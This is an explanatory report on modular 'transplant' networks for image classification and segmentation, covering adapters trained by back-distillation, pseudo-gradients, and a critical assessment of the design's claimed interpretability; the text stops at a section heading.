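# Neural networks built from reusable category and task modules, and whether they are easier to inspect

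## What the modules and adapters are, and what is claimed for them

A modular neural network is one that people assemble from parts with separate jobs, instead of training it as one piece. They can reuse a good part in other networks and add a new part without retraining the rest. They also hope that labelled parts will make the network easier to inspect. In computer vision, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) give the fullest description of such a design in *Network Transplanting*. They proposed building one large network, for many kinds of object and many tasks, from pieces of already trained networks. They also called the resulting network interpretable, a claim that is harder to judge than the engineering.

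### Convolutional networks in brief

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on known examples. Engineers often use convolutional networks for images. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of perhaps three by three weights, and slides them across the image. At each position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives large numbers wherever a dark patch borders a brighter patch to its right, so it detects one kind of edge.

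The numbers from one filter, laid out in a grid like the image, form a *feature map*. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 grids, or channels, and people usually call the whole stack a feature map too. The next layer runs its own filters over that stack. A few layers up, channels tend to respond to combinations of edges, such as the texture of fur or the shape of an ear.

A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) follows most convolutional layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutional layers could do no more than a single one. But the ReLU also destroys information. If most values in a feature map are negative, little of it reaches the output, which is a serious problem for anyone joining two networks.

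A *gradient* is a set of numbers that give how much a result changes for a small change in each quantity it depends on. In training, the result is usually the loss, a score of how wrong the output is, and the quantities are the weights. The training program computes the gradient, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A gradient can also be taken with respect to a feature map, to find the places and channels to which the output is most sensitive. To *freeze* a module is to keep its weights unchanged during a training step. Gradients still pass back through a frozen module to the parts of the network below it.

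Two tasks come up often in this report. *Classification* gives one label to a whole image. Zhang and colleagues use its simplest form, which handles one category at a time and outputs a single number for "cat" or "no cat". *Segmentation* gives a label to every pixel, so the output marks out the cat's shape. This output is a block of H × W × C numbers, where H and W are the height and width of the output image and C is the number of possible labels. For a picture of 500 by 375 pixels and two labels, "cat" and "background", the output has 375,000 numbers, compared with one for the classifier.

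### The three kinds of part

Zhang and colleagues call their assembled network a *transplant net*. It has category modules at the bottom, task modules at the top, and adapters in between.

| Part | What enters | What leaves | What it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category module | An image | A feature map for one category of object | Every task on that category |
| Adapter | The category module's feature map | A feature map that the task module can use | One pair of category and task |
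| Task module | The adapter's output | The result of one task, such as a score or a labelled image | Every category connected to it |

A category module comes from a *teacher net*, an ordinary network already trained on one category. Zhang and colleagues use the teacher net's bottom layers, *f*, as the category module and leave out the upper layers. The transplant net already has a task module, *g*, trained on other categories, so the adapter, *h*, is the only new piece. For an image *I*, the category module computes the feature map x = f(I), and the transplant net outputs g(h(x)).

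A "cat module" is named for its origin, as the lower layers of a network trained on cats. The procedure doesn't include a check that the features in those layers have much to do with cats in particular, and this depends partly on where the network is cut. A low cut probably yields little more than detectors of edges and textures, which any photograph would activate. A higher cut includes more features particular to cats, and perhaps also some of the teacher's original task.

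Suppose a user wants to know whether a photograph contains a cat and, if so, where. The cat module processes the photograph once and produces a feature map x. This map goes through one adapter to the classification module, which outputs a single score, and through a different adapter to the segmentation module, which outputs a block of numbers with a label for each pixel. For a photograph of a horse, the user switches to the horse module and its own two adapters and leaves the two task modules unchanged.

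The cat module may not work if it is plugged straight into the classification module, even if their sizes match, because the classification module was trained on features from a different set of lower layers. Channel 12 of those layers might have responded to hooves, for example, while channel 12 of the cat module responds to whiskers. Two separately trained networks need not number their features alike, or even learn the same features. The adapter has to convert one set of features into the other, and it is the only part that can be adjusted, since the modules on both sides of it are frozen. Ordinary training works poorly under this constraint, so Zhang and colleagues devised *back-distillation*, which trains the adapter to make the gradients at x match those in the teacher net.

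Unlike most modular networks built today, the transplant net has no mechanism for choosing a path. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists "explicit modularization" as one of five principles for designing language models that people can understand, and says that a routing mechanism picks the modules for each input. The best-known example is the mixture of experts, in which a small trained component sends each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks. In a transplant net, a person chooses the path by linking a category module to a task module "like building LEGO blocks", so there is no routing mechanism to explain. But the person has to know which category to ask about, and for a photograph with unknown contents would have to run one category's path after another.

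### How the network grows

A transplant net starts as a small network trained in the usual way on a few categories and tasks. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to extend it.

One way to add a task is to train a new task module on top of existing category modules. If the network has cat and dog modules and a classifier, someone with enough labelled pictures can train a segmenter on the features from the cat and dog modules. This method involves no transplanting, and it requires labels just as ordinary training does.

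The method is named after transplanting, which adds a category module taken from another net. Suppose the transplant net has a classifier but no horse module, and a separate teacher net handles horses. The builders keep the teacher's lower layers as the horse module, freeze both that module and the classifier, and train an adapter between them with few or no labelled pictures. They can also bring over other task modules that sit on the teacher's lower layers, such as one that estimates the animal's pose. The pose module will work only for horses, because no other category module connects to it yet.

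The remaining operation fills these gaps by training new adapters between modules already in the net, for example from the cat module to the pose module. But back-distillation needs a teacher net for the same task and category, and there may be no network that estimates the pose of cats. The builders would then have to find labelled examples, which transplanting is meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tested only the training of adapters, so a large net that grows by all three operations is still a plan.

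Covering every combination of 20 categories and 5 tasks would take 100 separate networks. A transplant net can do the same 100 jobs with 20 category modules and 5 task modules, plus an adapter for each category-task pair in use. That means up to 100 adapters, or only 20 if every category is used just with the classifier. The number of modules grows with the sum of categories and tasks, while the maximum number of adapters grows with their product. With 100 categories and 10 tasks, there would be 110 modules and up to 1,000 adapters.

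The number of adapters hardly matters for storage as long as they are small, but it might matter a good deal for inspection. The 25 modules have meaningful names. There are four times as many adapters, each identified only by the pair it joins, and every result the network produces passes through one of these adapters.

### Why old abilities survive

When engineers train a network that recognises cats to recognise horses as well, it usually gets worse at recognising cats, because the new training changes the weights that the old ability depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and much of the work on networks that learn one thing after another is about reducing it.

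Adding a category to a transplant net cannot change its scores for existing categories, as long as the modules stay frozen. The path for classifying cats consists of the cat module, one adapter and the classification module. Adding horses changes only the weights of the horse adapter, so no experiment is needed to establish that a given photograph of a cat will produce exactly the same score as before.

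An earlier design, from *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016), adds a new column of layers for each task, freezes the old columns, and lets the new column use their features through lateral connections. This prevents the network from forgetting earlier tasks, but makes it grow rapidly as tasks are added.

The guarantee holds only while the modules stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that once a net has many modules, its makers might fine-tune a task module using the features of several categories, or a category module using gradients from several tasks, to make each more general. After that, the score for the old photograph can change. They leave open whether such tuning would help or harm when there are few training pictures, which they call a difficult question for future work. Freezing also preserves a module's faults. If the segmentation module draws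 poor outlines around thin legs, it will have the same weakness with every category connected later.

### The claim that the network is interpretable

Zhang and colleagues write, "Dividing a network into functionally meaningful modules makes the network interpretable." Each category module stands for a category, and each task module stands for a task. The structure also shows which parts matter to an application, because to segment cats, a person links the cat module to the segmentation module and leaves the others out. A year later, *Network Transplanting (extended abstract)* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added the claim that the design "clarifies the functional meaning of each intermediate network module" and so makes it easier to control how knowledge moves from one network to another.

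In a table comparing three approaches, the extended abstract also rates interpretability as "Low" for a network trained directly on many tasks, "Usually low" for the various methods of transfer and continual learning, and "High" for transplanting. No measurement supports these ratings. The experiments measure classification errors and the accuracy of segmented pixels, and a network can do well on both without being easier to inspect than any other.

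The abstract of the December 2018 version describes the structure as "functionally interpretable". The revised 2024 abstract replaces this with "functionally modular" and does not use the word "interpretable". The claim may not have changed much, since the 2024 abstract still contrasts the design with "black-box representations" and refers to "functionally meaningful modules". But "modular" is the safer word, because anyone can confirm it from a diagram of the network.

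The claim concerns the large parts of the network and the links between them. Zhang and colleagues contrast their work with studies that try to give a meaning to single filters in the middle of a network, which they do not attempt to do. The cat module contains layers of ordinary filters, and the design gives no more insight into those than one would have into the filters of any convolutional network.

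Even at that level, "interpretable" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a network is interpretable if people can tell which parts took part in producing a result. The transplant net has this property by construction, which has some value. Gao and colleagues would probably count it as designed-in rather than after-the-fact interpretability. Their test is whether the interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output, and the modules meet that condition. But the test presupposes that the components are interpretable. On the strong reading, the label on each module must be a *faithful* explanation, one that matches what the module actually computes, and the construction does not guarantee this.

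Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), who build modular image networks, warn in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that "architectural separation does not guarantee that modules acquire meaningful functional roles". They point out that a modular network can still hold its information in a redundant or tangled form. To address this, they make groups of neurons compete for each image during training, in the hope that specialists emerge. This is nearly the opposite of deciding beforehand what each module will specialize in.

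The strong reading is really several claims in one, and a network could pass on some and fail on others. Four questions separate them:

1. Can people locate a fault in one module and repair it there? If the net misses black cats, it should be possible to find out whether the cat module, the adapter or the task module is to blame, and to fix that part without breaking the paths that share it.
2. Does a module do only the job in its name? A "segmentation module" that has absorbed a lot about the shape of dogs, because its makers trained it on dogs, has a misleading label.
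3. Do features keep their meaning across an adapter? An adapter might carry "pointed ear" over to whatever stands for pointed ears in the task module. Or it might find some other combination of numbers that happens to give the right output.
4. Is the computation any simpler? Cutting a tangle into 25 labelled pieces helps less if every piece is still a tangle.

### Terms for testing the claim

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from other kinds of network, and from neuroscience before that, so a few terms need fixing.

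*Structural modularity* is the degree to which a network's connections lie within groups of units rather than between them. It depends only on the wiring. The usual measure, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) calculate Q for the simplest case, two equal groups with every possible connection inside each group and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. The result is Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Q is at its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between the groups, about 0.41 when a tenth of the possible connections are present, and 0 when all of them are present and the groups have merged.

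The category modules in a transplant net are about as separate from each other as wiring can make them. The cat and horse modules, for example, have no direct connection and meet only in the task modules above them. Category modules are less separate from task modules, because the adapter between them passes on an entire feature map.

*Functional specialisation* is the degree to which a part serves one function and not others. People often treat it and modular wiring as the same thing. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, start from a definition that requires both, "composable subnetworks that can operate independently". Specialisation is harder to define than wiring, and in their later paper Béna and Goodman draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules for four properties that a specialised part should have. It should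 carry out only a piece of the overall job, respond only to certain kinds of input, leave other modules working if it is damaged, and have limited access to information outside itself.

A cat module meets most of the requirements on that list. It supplies features and leaves the task to other modules, it receives only the image, and breaking it does not harm the horse module. It has trouble with the requirement about inputs, because it accepts any photograph, and given a horse it will produce features of the horse, possibly quite useful ones. Zhang and colleagues rely on something close to this, since they chose to work with mammals because similar bodies make the features of one category transferable to another. This helps with transplanting modules, but it also makes the name "cat module" somewhat inaccurate.

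*Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see which abilities disappear. In the simplest version, the experimenter sets the outputs of some units to zero and runs the tests again. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes how researchers silenced the face-selective units in the first five ReLU layers of an image network, but not in later layers. The next layer's response to faces then fell sharply relative to its response to other kinds of image. Ablation is a stronger test than watching which units are active, because a unit can be active without contributing to the result.

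A single ablation is weak evidence that a part is specialized. If removing part A ruins face recognition, A may process faces, or face recognition may be a more delicate ability that any damage would have ruined. Neuropsychologists had the same problem with brain injuries and addressed it by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which removing part A harms function A but spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) give the standard example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*. Patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

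Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience. They apply it to artificial networks, but the part they remove need not be a set of units. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two units' outputs and another depends on their difference. Switching off either unit damages both functions, but an experimenter can cancel the sum while keeping the difference, which disables the first function and leaves the second intact. So a failure to find specialised units does not prove that the functions are mixed together.

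Deleting the cat module from a transplant net leaves it unable to find cats but still able to find horses, and deleting the horse module does the reverse. This perfect double dissociation doesn't show that the cat module is really about cats, because it follows from the wiring and from the fact that a person picks the path. It would be just as perfect if the two modules were exact copies. Finding out what the cat module is about would take a different test, such as training an adapter for cats on top of the horse module and seeing how much worse it does, or ablating units inside a module.

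Ramminger and colleagues caution that, even in a well-made test, damage to one part of a complicated system can interrupt a function that the whole system carries out. The interruption doesn't show that the function was located in the damaged part. This mistake would be easy to make with adapters. Removing the adapter between the cat module and the segmenter stops cat segmentation, even though the adapter doesn't do the segmenting.

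A *circuit* is a small set of units or connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour of a network. Experimenters test a candidate circuit by ablating (switching off) everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) precisely defines a circuit as a minimal part of the network's graph of components and connections that keeps performance on a task within a chosen margin ε of the original. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it more loosely, as a sparse part of the graph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full performance, and its definition is deliberately dependent on the search method. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the search method.

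Circuits and modules can partly overlap. The builders of a transplant net decide where the cat module ends before anyone has examined what it does, but the circuit for segmenting cats has to be found by experiment. It might include a few channels of the cat module, most of the adapter and a small part of the segmenter. If that circuit were much smaller than the corresponding one in an ordinary network trained whole for the same tasks, that would be a good reason to call the modular computation simpler. Zhang and colleagues did not look for circuits in either kind of network.

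## How an adapter is trained between two frozen modules

When the builders of a transplant net connect a cat module to a classifier trained only on dogs, there are two routes from the cat module's features x = f(I) to a score. One runs through g_T, the upper layers of the teacher net, which already recognises cats. The other runs through the adapter h and the dog-trained classification module, written g_S from here on:

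y_T = g_T(x)

y_S = g_S(h(x))

The builders train only the weights of h, aiming for g_S(h(x)) ≈ g_T(x) for any features the cat module can produce. They can then discard g_T.

On its own, g_S gives high scores to dogs. For the transplant net to give high scores to cats, the small adapter must turn a cat's features into features that g_S scores as it would a dog's.

Zhang and colleagues built adapters from one or three convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU. They cut VGG-16, a standard image network with 13 convolutional layers, after its second convolutional layer, where the feature map has 64 channels. In most of their tests, the adapter's filters were one pixel wide, so each output channel was a weighted sum of the 64 input channels at the same position. Such a layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, excluding biases, compared with about 138 million in all of VGG-16.

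### Why ordinary training gets little signal

The obvious method is to show the network labelled pictures, compute the loss from y_S, and adjust h by its gradient. This works well when g_S is trainable too. If both parts start with random weights, some positive values pass through the ReLUs to the output, so a gradient flows back from the loss, and g_S can adapt to whatever h produces. When g_S is already trained and frozen, only h can adapt.

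Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained task module responds only to a narrow range of inputs, and they call the remaining inputs its *forgotten space*. The module's ReLUs block most of the information in features from this space. An adapter with random weights will usually produce such features, so it receives little gradient to learn from.

A single ReLU unit shows the difficulty. Suppose a unit at the bottom of g_S receives one number z and outputs ReLU(2z − 6). For pictures of dogs, z lay between 4 and 6, so the output ranged from 2 to 6. Now let the adapter have one weight, a, and compute z = ax, with x = 2 for some picture of a cat. If a starts at 0.5, then z = 1 and the unit outputs ReLU(−4) = 0. The output stays 0 for any a below 1.5, so the derivative with respect to a is 0 and training on this picture does not change a. Yet a = 2.5 would give z = 5, in the middle of the unit's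 usual input range, where the derivative is 2 × 2 = 4.

A real task module has many units, and a random adapter won't silence all of them, so the gradient gets weaker and less informative but seldom disappears. Zhang and colleagues trained a three-layer adapter on labels alone, then plotted the responses of a layer near the output. The units in that layer responded weakly, and their responses varied less between pictures than with back-distillation. This fits their account, but it compares two training methods and doesn't measure the size of the forgotten space.

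### How well founded "forgotten space" is

Zhang and colleagues take the idea from information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network in training first fits its examples and then compresses, discarding details of the input that don't help to predict the answer. The theory is disputed, partly over ReLUs. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) recount in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that later experiments found compression in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, but not in networks with ReLUs, which still did well on new data. Westphal and colleagues do find compression in ReLU networks using a different measure they propose, based on information that several features carry only jointly.

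Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured information loss more directly in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They took nine trained image networks and used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output. In seven of them, including VGG-16, they could recover nearly all of the input's variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one pixel. This shows that trained layers lose information, but when they also tested layers with random weights, they found that the effect of training varied across networks. The best predictor of loss was how much a layer reduced the number of values it received. This counts against the account in Zhang and colleagues, where features in an untrained network cover the whole space and training creates the forgotten part.

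The adapter would face this difficulty even if that picture were wrong, as long as the frozen g_S responds weakly to inputs unlike the ones it was trained on. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) provides separate evidence for such weak responses. It reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often converge to a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Where the output is nearly constant, its gradient is nearly zero. The finding is about unfamiliar inputs to whole networks, while an adapter feeds unfamiliar features into the middle of one, but a similar pattern probably holds there.

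The closest recent parallel is in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, by Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They joined the lower layers of DINOv2, a large vision model with 24 layers, to the upper layers of another, SigLIP2, froze both, and trained only a small connecting network on labelled satellite images. Training on the labels gave an accuracy of 68.6% with the join after layer 22 and 25.1% with the join after layer 2. But when they first trained the connecting network to reproduce SigLIP2's own final features, and only then used the labels, accuracy with the join after layer 2 rose to 51.7%. So a much better solution existed for that join than training on the labels alone had found.

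Mai and colleagues attribute this to the many frozen layers that the gradient has to cross. Their models are Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and typically use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, so units stuck at zero can't be the whole explanation. Zhang's join is also shallow. It comes after the second of 13 convolutional layers, so nearly all of the network is frozen above it.

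### Merged features, and the limits of copying outputs

An adapter can also merge features that should stay distinct. If it adds two channels together, the features (1, 4) and (4, 1) both become 5, so the modules above receive the same input for both. Zhang and colleagues call this a many-to-one projection. Some merging is harmless, because a classifier has to give all cats similar scores, but merging a cat's features with a horse's is harmful.

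They add that a bad start tends to persist, because backpropagation computes each gradient at the current projection, h(x). Training can therefore separate two merged pictures only along directions to which g_S responds at that point. If g_S responds to very little there, the pictures stay merged.

The adapter can be trained with guidance from the teacher network as well as from labels. In ordinary *distillation*, a network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Copying the features in the middle layers often helps too, but g_S and g_T were trained separately, so their middle layers don't correspond and only the final outputs have a shared meaning.

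For a classifier with one output, this leaves a single number per picture. Segmentation gives a number for every pixel and label, and Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary distillation only on segmentation. Even so, any error in the output must pass back through the same frozen g_S to reach the adapter, as the error from a label does.

The remedy that worked for Mai and colleagues, training the adapter to reproduce the model's final features, would not have worked here either. It makes sense for SigLIP2 because its final features are useful for any picture. But when a dog classifier looks at a cat, its final features lead to "no dog", so an adapter trained to reproduce them would give the wrong answer.

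### Matching gradients instead of outputs

Back-distillation relies on the fact that if two functions are equal throughout a region, their slopes are equal there too. If g_S(h(x)) equals g_T(x) around some feature map x, a small change to any entry of x must change both scores by the same amount. The adapter can therefore be trained to reproduce the teacher's gradient.

An output may have many numbers, so Zhang and colleagues let J be any function that turns an output into one number, such as the score of one label at one pixel. They define two gradients with respect to x:

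D_S = ∂J(y_S)/∂x for the transplant net

D_T = ∂J(y_T)/∂x for the teacher net

If the transplant net computes the same function as the teacher, D_S must be proportional to D_T for every choice of J. The condition is proportionality rather than equality because features and gradients in separately trained networks can differ in overall size.

Correct gradients are necessary but not sufficient for correct scores. If the transplant net's score were always 5 too high, its gradients would still be perfect. A smaller problem is that two functions can be close in value but have quite different slopes if one has a fine ripple, so correct gradients are strictly necessary only when the functions are exactly equal.

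Matching gradients gives the adapter much more training signal than matching scores. With a standard VGG-16 input of 224 × 224 pixels, the feature map at the cut has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 entries. The gradient has one number for each entry, while a classifier's output is a single number. Neither gradient requires labeled images.

The loss for training the adapter then has two terms:

Loss = L(y_S, t) + λ‖αD_S − D_T‖²

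L(y_S, t) is the task loss, which compares the transplant net's output with the correct answer t. The double-bar term is the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. α brings the gradients to the same scale, and λ sets the weight of the gradient term relative to the task loss. Builders who have no labels train on the gradient term alone.

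### The circular problem and the pseudo-gradients

The real gradient D_S is nearly useless at the start of training. A ReLU passes the gradient only if the unit was active for the input picture, so D_S depends on the feature maps in h and g_S, which are chaotic when the adapter is random. Training a decent adapter requires informative gradients, but the gradients are informative only once the adapter is decent. Zhang and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

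Their solution is to replace D_S and D_T with *pseudo-gradients*, here written P_S and P_T, which don't depend on feature maps. A program computes a gradient one layer at a time, working back from the output. Convolutions can be left as they are, because their derivative depends only on the filter weights. Several other layers need a substitute derivative, including max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest value in each small block, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

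| Step of the backward pass | What the real gradient depends on | What the pseudo-gradient uses |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | How J changes with the output | Random numbers between −1 and 1 |
| Convolution | The filter weights | The filter weights |
| ReLU | Which units were active for this picture | Everything passes, or a random mask decides |
| Max-pooling | Which value in each block was largest | An equal share for every value, as in average-pooling |
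| Dropout | Which units were off | Nothing; the step is left out |

The "dummy" derivative of the ReLU has two versions. The first passes the gradient unchanged. The second passes it only where a randomly drawn feature map is positive, and uses the same map for g_S and g_T so that the two pseudo-gradients are comparable.

The random numbers at the output replace different choices of J. For segmentation, they fill a block the same size as the output. A classifier has only one output, but Zhang and colleagues still start from a random 7 by 7 grid in their main classification test and get correspondingly larger gradient maps. In a simpler test, they start from the number 1 and rely on random ReLU masks in the task module for variety.

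Adjusting the adapter requires computing how P_S changes with the adapter's weights, which is a gradient of a gradient. Zhang and colleagues treat the whole backward pass as an ordinary network. Its input is the random grid, its layers are convolutions with the filters flipped, and its output is P_S. They then apply backpropagation to that network and call the procedure "back-back-propagation". This applies only to the distillation term. The task loss still uses the real ReLUs and gradients, so it is as prone to blocked signals as before.

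With these substitutions, calculating a pseudo-gradient requires no pictures, because P_S and P_T depend only on the weights of the two networks and on random numbers. In effect, the distillation term compares the two networks' weights, which is why the method can work without labelled pictures.

A one-layer adapter suits this comparison well. If α is held constant, P_S is a linear function of the adapter's weights, so the distillation term becomes a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line, and training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Three layers are much harder. Suppose each layer has one weight, and compare two adapters with weights (2, 3, 1) and (−2, −3, 1). The pseudo-gradient ignores the ReLUs and multiplies the weights, which gives 6 in both cases, so the distillation term is the same for both adapters. But for a positive feature x, the first adapter outputs 6x,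 while the second outputs zero because its first layer turns x into −2x, which the ReLU sets to zero.

That may partly explain why, in the test without labels, a one-layer adapter had an error rate below 2% and a three-layer adapter did no better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues instead say that deeper adapters are more flexible and so need stronger supervision to avoid overfitting.

The theory also has a gap. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same real gradients, but they needn't have the same pseudo-gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the pseudo-gradients match too, but a small example shows that they can differ. Let one network compute ReLU(x) and another ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features that come directly from a ReLU and a pooling layer are never negative, so the two networks agree on every feature they will receive. But if gradients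 pass through every ReLU unchanged, the pseudo-gradient is 1 for the first network and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second, because the ReLU(−x) unit contributes −1 even though it is never active. The method is therefore best seen as a heuristic and has to be judged by how well the adapters work.

Some methods for ordinary training also replace the ReLU's derivative. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes one that keeps the ReLU in the forward pass but uses a smooth substitute for its derivative in the backward pass, so that inactive units still receive a gradient. With the best substitute, VGG-16 reached 88.35% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, against 78.50% for a network that used the same smooth function in both passes. A cruder substitute, which lets a small constant fraction of the gradient through, brought no gain. The choice of substitute evidently matters, and the one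 in back-distillation is cruder still. However, the smooth substitutes help train a whole network on labels, while back-distillation uses its dummy derivatives only to compare two networks.

### Putting the two networks on the same scale

Feature values from separately trained networks can differ greatly in magnitude. If g_S was trained on inputs around 5 and the cat module produces values around 0.5, even the right combination of channels may be too small to activate the units of g_S. In the earlier example, the unit ReLU(2z − 6) is active only when z is above 3.

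Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the cat module's features by a fixed number β before they enter the adapter's convolutional layers. To calculate β, they divide the average size of the features that g_S normally receives by the average size of the cat module's features. The size of a feature map is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the values above, β would be 5 / 0.5 = 10. Calculating these averages requires some pictures from both the old categories and the new one, so "without training samples" means only that the adapter is trained without labelled examples of the task.

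The factor α, the average size of P_T divided by the average size of P_S, does the same for gradients. If the teacher's pseudo-gradients were typically four times as large, α would be 4, and the distillation term would penalise differences in pattern and not just in overall size. Zhang and colleagues also scale λ, setting it to 10 divided by the average of P_T for classification and 1 divided by that average for segmentation.

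### Earlier work on matching gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) had already matched gradients in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*. They trained student networks to copy both a teacher's outputs and its *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. They also showed why this should help. If a student is trained to match the teacher's output on an input with a little random noise of size σ added, the average squared error equals the squared error on the clean input, plus σ² times the squared difference between the Jacobians, plus negligible terms. Matching the Jacobian at one point is therefore roughly like matching the output at all nearby points.

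Jacobian matching helped most when labelled data were scarce, which is the situation transplanting is meant for. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a four-layer student on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With five pictures per class, adding Jacobian matching to training with labels and output matching raised accuracy from 26.97% to 33.39%. With all 500 pictures per class, it lowered accuracy from 56.65% to 54.57%.

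When the researchers tried to match Jacobians in deeper networks while transferring knowledge from one dataset to another, training couldn't reduce the Jacobian loss at all. They suspected that gradients of gradients were vanishing as they passed through the network. They instead matched the gradients of a summary of a middle layer, after scaling each gradient to the same length. Even then, training reduced the Jacobian loss by about 26% at the shallowest layer they tried and by only 1% at the deepest.

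This is good independent evidence that real gradients are hard to match through many layers. Srinivas and Fleuret had an easier task in one respect, because they could train every weight in the student, while Zhang and colleagues can train only the adapter, at the far end of a frozen module. Zhang and colleagues consider two differences from the earlier method essential. They balance the size of the activations in the two networks, and they use pseudo-gradients instead of real ones. As a result, they can't rely on the argument about noisy inputs, which holds only for real gradients.

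### What a matched gradient leaves undecided

More than one adapter can meet the gradient condition. Suppose x has two entries, the adapter turns them into two new entries, z₁ and z₂, and there are no ReLUs. The frozen task module has weights (2, 0), so its score is 2z₁, whatever the value of z₂. The teacher's gradient is (1, 3), so the teacher's score is x₁ + 3x₂.

The adapter is a two-by-two matrix of weights, and its first row determines z₁. The gradient of the new score with respect to x is twice this first row, so the row must be (0.5, 1.5) to match the teacher's gradient of (1, 3). For the features x = (2, 1), this gives z₁ = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and a score of 5, the same as the teacher's 2 + 3. The second row can be anything, because g_S multiplies z₂ by zero.

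| Second row of the adapter | What g_S receives for x = (2, 1) | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | (1, 3) | 5 |
| (1, 0) | (2.5, 2) | (1, 3) | 5 |
| (7, −4) | (2.5, 10) | (1, 3) | 5 |

All three adapters are perfect by both the gradient test and the score, yet they send different features to the task module. If z₂ stood for pointed ears in the network that g_S came from, the adapters' outputs for the same cat would represent pointed ears as absent, present and strongly present. Experiments are needed to show whether real joining layers do anything similar.

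A real task module gives the adapter less freedom than this simplified example does. If the example's module had a second output that depended on z₂, matching that output's gradient would fix the second row too. In a convolutional network, each random draw at the output and each position in the feature map adds another constraint. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much freedom is left under all these constraints.

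Random ReLU masks also add constraints, but these depend on how the hidden units are numbered. Suppose the score 2z₁ is the sum of two hidden units, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and the teacher's score is the sum of the hidden units x₁ and 3x₂. A mask that keeps only the first unit in each network forces z₁ + z₂ to equal x₁, and a mask that keeps only the second forces z₁ − z₂ to equal 3x₂. Together they fix the adapter's second row at (0.5, −1.5). Numbering the teacher's two units in the opposite order would give (−0.5, 1.5) instead, although the teacher's scores would be the same. The masks pair units by position, and there is no reason to expect units at the same position in separately trained networks to correspond.

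This pairing probably did no harm in the simpler test. There, Zhang and colleagues inserted an adapter into an already trained network, so the modules above it were apparently the same in teacher and student. For transplanting between different networks, they used a mask only at the lowest ReLU of the classification module. The mask blocked the same image locations in every channel, and locations, unlike channels, correspond from one network to another.

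## What the transplanting experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested back-distillation in three experiments using five animal categories (cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep). The first experiment put an adapter inside a network that already worked. The other two connected the category modules of four animals to a task module from a dog network, once for classification and once for segmentation.

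### The networks and the baselines

For classification, Zhang and colleagues trained one VGG-16 network per animal on PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with outlined body parts. They followed the settings of *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017), with pictures cropped to the animal as positive examples and pictures of other categories as negative examples. When trained on all the training pictures, the networks had error rates of 1.6% for cats, 0.6% for cows, 4.1% for dogs, 1.6% for horses and 1.0% for sheep, an average of 1.78%.

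The segmenters follow the design in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* by Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014). It turns the last layers of a classifier into convolutions, so the network outputs a coarse grid of scores, which it then enlarges to the size of the picture. The version used here, FCN-8s, sharpens the result with predictions from two lower layers. Both layers lie above the point where Zhang and colleagues cut the network, so everything still passes through the adapter. The five original segmenters labelled between 94.6% and 95.8% of pixels correctly.

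Zhang and colleagues then trained adapters with 10, 20, 50 or 100 labelled pictures, and in the first experiment they also trained them with no labelled pictures. As baselines, they trained the same adapter on the task loss alone or, for segmentation only, by ordinary distillation.

This is a fair way to compare methods of training adapters, but it leaves out fine-tuning a whole network, which an engineer with 100 labelled pictures would probably try first. The teacher net is also a working network for the same animal and task, trained on all the labelled pictures. Only the last step therefore uses few labels, and someone who just wants to classify cats can keep using the teacher. The benefit of transplanting is a task module that several animals can share.

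### How much of a cat is in the cat module

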